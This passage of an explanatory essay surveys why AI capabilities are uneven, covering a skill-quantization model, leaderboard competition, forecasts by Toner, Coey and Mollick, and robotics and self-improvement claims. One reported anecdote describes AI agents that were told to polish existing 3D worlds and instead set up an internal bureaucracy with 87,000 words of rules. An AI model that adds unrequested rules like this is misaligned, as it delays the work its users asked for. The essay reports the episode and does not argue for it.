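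The quantization model can produce both outcomes at once. With α = 0.4, a model with 1,000 skills lacks the skills needed for 5% of uses, and a model with 10,000 skills lacks those needed for 2%. The two models look similar in everyday use, even though the larger one has 9,000 skills that the smaller one lacks. Each has learned the common skills and missed the rare ones. Gundlach and colleagues explain the convergence they found in much the same way, saying that larger models go on to master narrower and less common abilities.

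Their evidence from real models is mixed. By 2025, the best model in a low price range had moved close to the best model overall on the MMLU-Pro knowledge test. When they grouped models by number of parameters instead, the gap looked constant or growing, but they call those data inconclusive. They are also unsure whether the argument holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which change what models learn as well as how well they learn it.

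Competition gives developers another reason to converge. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models developers who choose how much to invest in each category of capability. A developer has more room to improve where it lags, and competition rewards it for catching up. Under certain conditions, these two forces close the gaps between developers. The gaps may persist if developers invest very different amounts or if some kinds of investment have little effect on a capability.

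Competition of this kind may make each model more even across the categories on a leaderboard, but it puts no pressure on developers to fix a weakness that all their rivals share and no leaderboard measures. Models could therefore end up closely matching one another and failing at the same tasks.

### What forecasters expect

Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that AI may keep improving while remaining bad at some important things. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, gives four main reasons:

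- Some work, such as planning a child's summer camps, is hard to check automatically.
- A developer can paste a whole code base into a model, but not the knowledge of which university office to call when a payment system refuses a form.
- Scientists can use AI among cooperative colleagues, whereas military users and public websites face people who try to make it fail.
- Much work that looks purely intellectual depends on physical experience, such as years of tinkering in a laboratory.

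The first and last reasons concern what models can learn, and in a scaling model they would appear as slower growth in some domains. Missing context and hostile users, however, would make AI uneven in practice even if its underlying skills were even, so more compute for weak skills would not remove these two causes.

Toner compares AI progress to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box, where the temperature evens out eventually but hot and cold patches last a long time. She does not claim that jaggedness will last forever, but while it does, what happens to people depends on the order in which capabilities arrive.

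Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, goes further, saying that the gap between AI's best and worst performance is already growing because the best keeps rising while the worst remains well below human level. He gives no measurements. This gap is also a poor guide to typical experience, since one persistent failure keeps it large even if such failures become rare, and in the quantization model there is always some skill the AI has not learned.

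If Coey is right, AI will be far better than people at most things by the time its weakest skill reaches human level. He therefore regards worst-case performance as a lagging indicator. He also doubts that science will be the last area in which people lead. He suggests that an AI might reproduce Einstein's 1905 discoveries from what was known in 1904 and still lose to the best human at selling business software.

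Coey's economic argument implies that developers who sell autonomous agents have a strong incentive to improve their models' weak skills. Suppose a job has ten steps, and a model succeeds 99% of the time on nine of them and 60% on the other. It completes the whole job 55% of the time. Improving the nine strong steps to 99.9% raises the completion rate only to 59%, while improving the weak one to 90% raises it to 82%. But Coey also expects companies to reorganise jobs so that people do the steps at which AI is weak, which would reduce the incentive to improve those skills.

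Ethan Mollick thinks the nature of AI's jaggedness has changed. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026), he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" that, or "Jagged AGI". In his experience, its remaining weaknesses are mostly failures of taste and judgment, no longer simple errors or hallucinations.

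A Wharton professor asked an AI model to recreate a famously difficult literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next included a childish game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but had not detected any of them on its own. A research paper it wrote for him grew to 182 pages because it answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese news report from 新智元, describes another of his projects, in which he told a group of AI agents to stop building new 3D worlds and polish the existing ones. The agents responded by setting up an internal bureaucracy with 87,000 words of rules.

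These are one user's impressions of tasks he chose himself, but they fit the argument about verification. Factual errors are relatively easy to detect and penalise in training, whereas nobody has an exact test for when a paper is long enough. His impressions also suggest that the trend could be hard to track, because the remaining weaknesses may be those that benchmarks measure worst. Mollick makes no firm forecast, but wonders "a bit anxiously, how long it will last" in a passage quoted by Downes (2026) in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*.

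Others expect general training to fill the gaps. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi reports Anthropic's claim that the model controls robots much better than its predecessors, including on tasks it was never explicitly trained for. On a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, it beat other frontier models and most systems built specifically for robots. An Anthropic employee said robotics "will fall to the bitter lesson too", referring to the observation that general methods with more compute tend to beat methods designed for a particular problem.

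Physical work is one of the areas where Toner says AI lags, so this would be important evidence of transfer if outsiders confirmed it. For now, it is a developer's claim about its own product. The model may also have been trained on similar tasks, even if it wasn't explicitly trained on these. And the tasks Anthropic showed, such as unscrewing a bottle cap, are far simpler than improvising equipment in a chemistry laboratory.

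A more radical expectation is that AI will take over AI research and then fix its own weaknesses. Faster, Please's *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its successor without human help. His estimate does not address jaggedness, and an AI that can build a better model might still direct most of its effort to skills that are easy to measure. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) takes self-improving AI seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

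Faster research could help models overcome each weakness sooner without making their capabilities any more even. In the earlier example, one domain's time horizon was a tenth of another's and both doubled every four months, which put the weaker domain 13 months behind. If automated research cut both doubling times to one month, the weaker domain would reach the stronger one's present level in a little over three months, but its time horizon would still be a tenth of the stronger one's.
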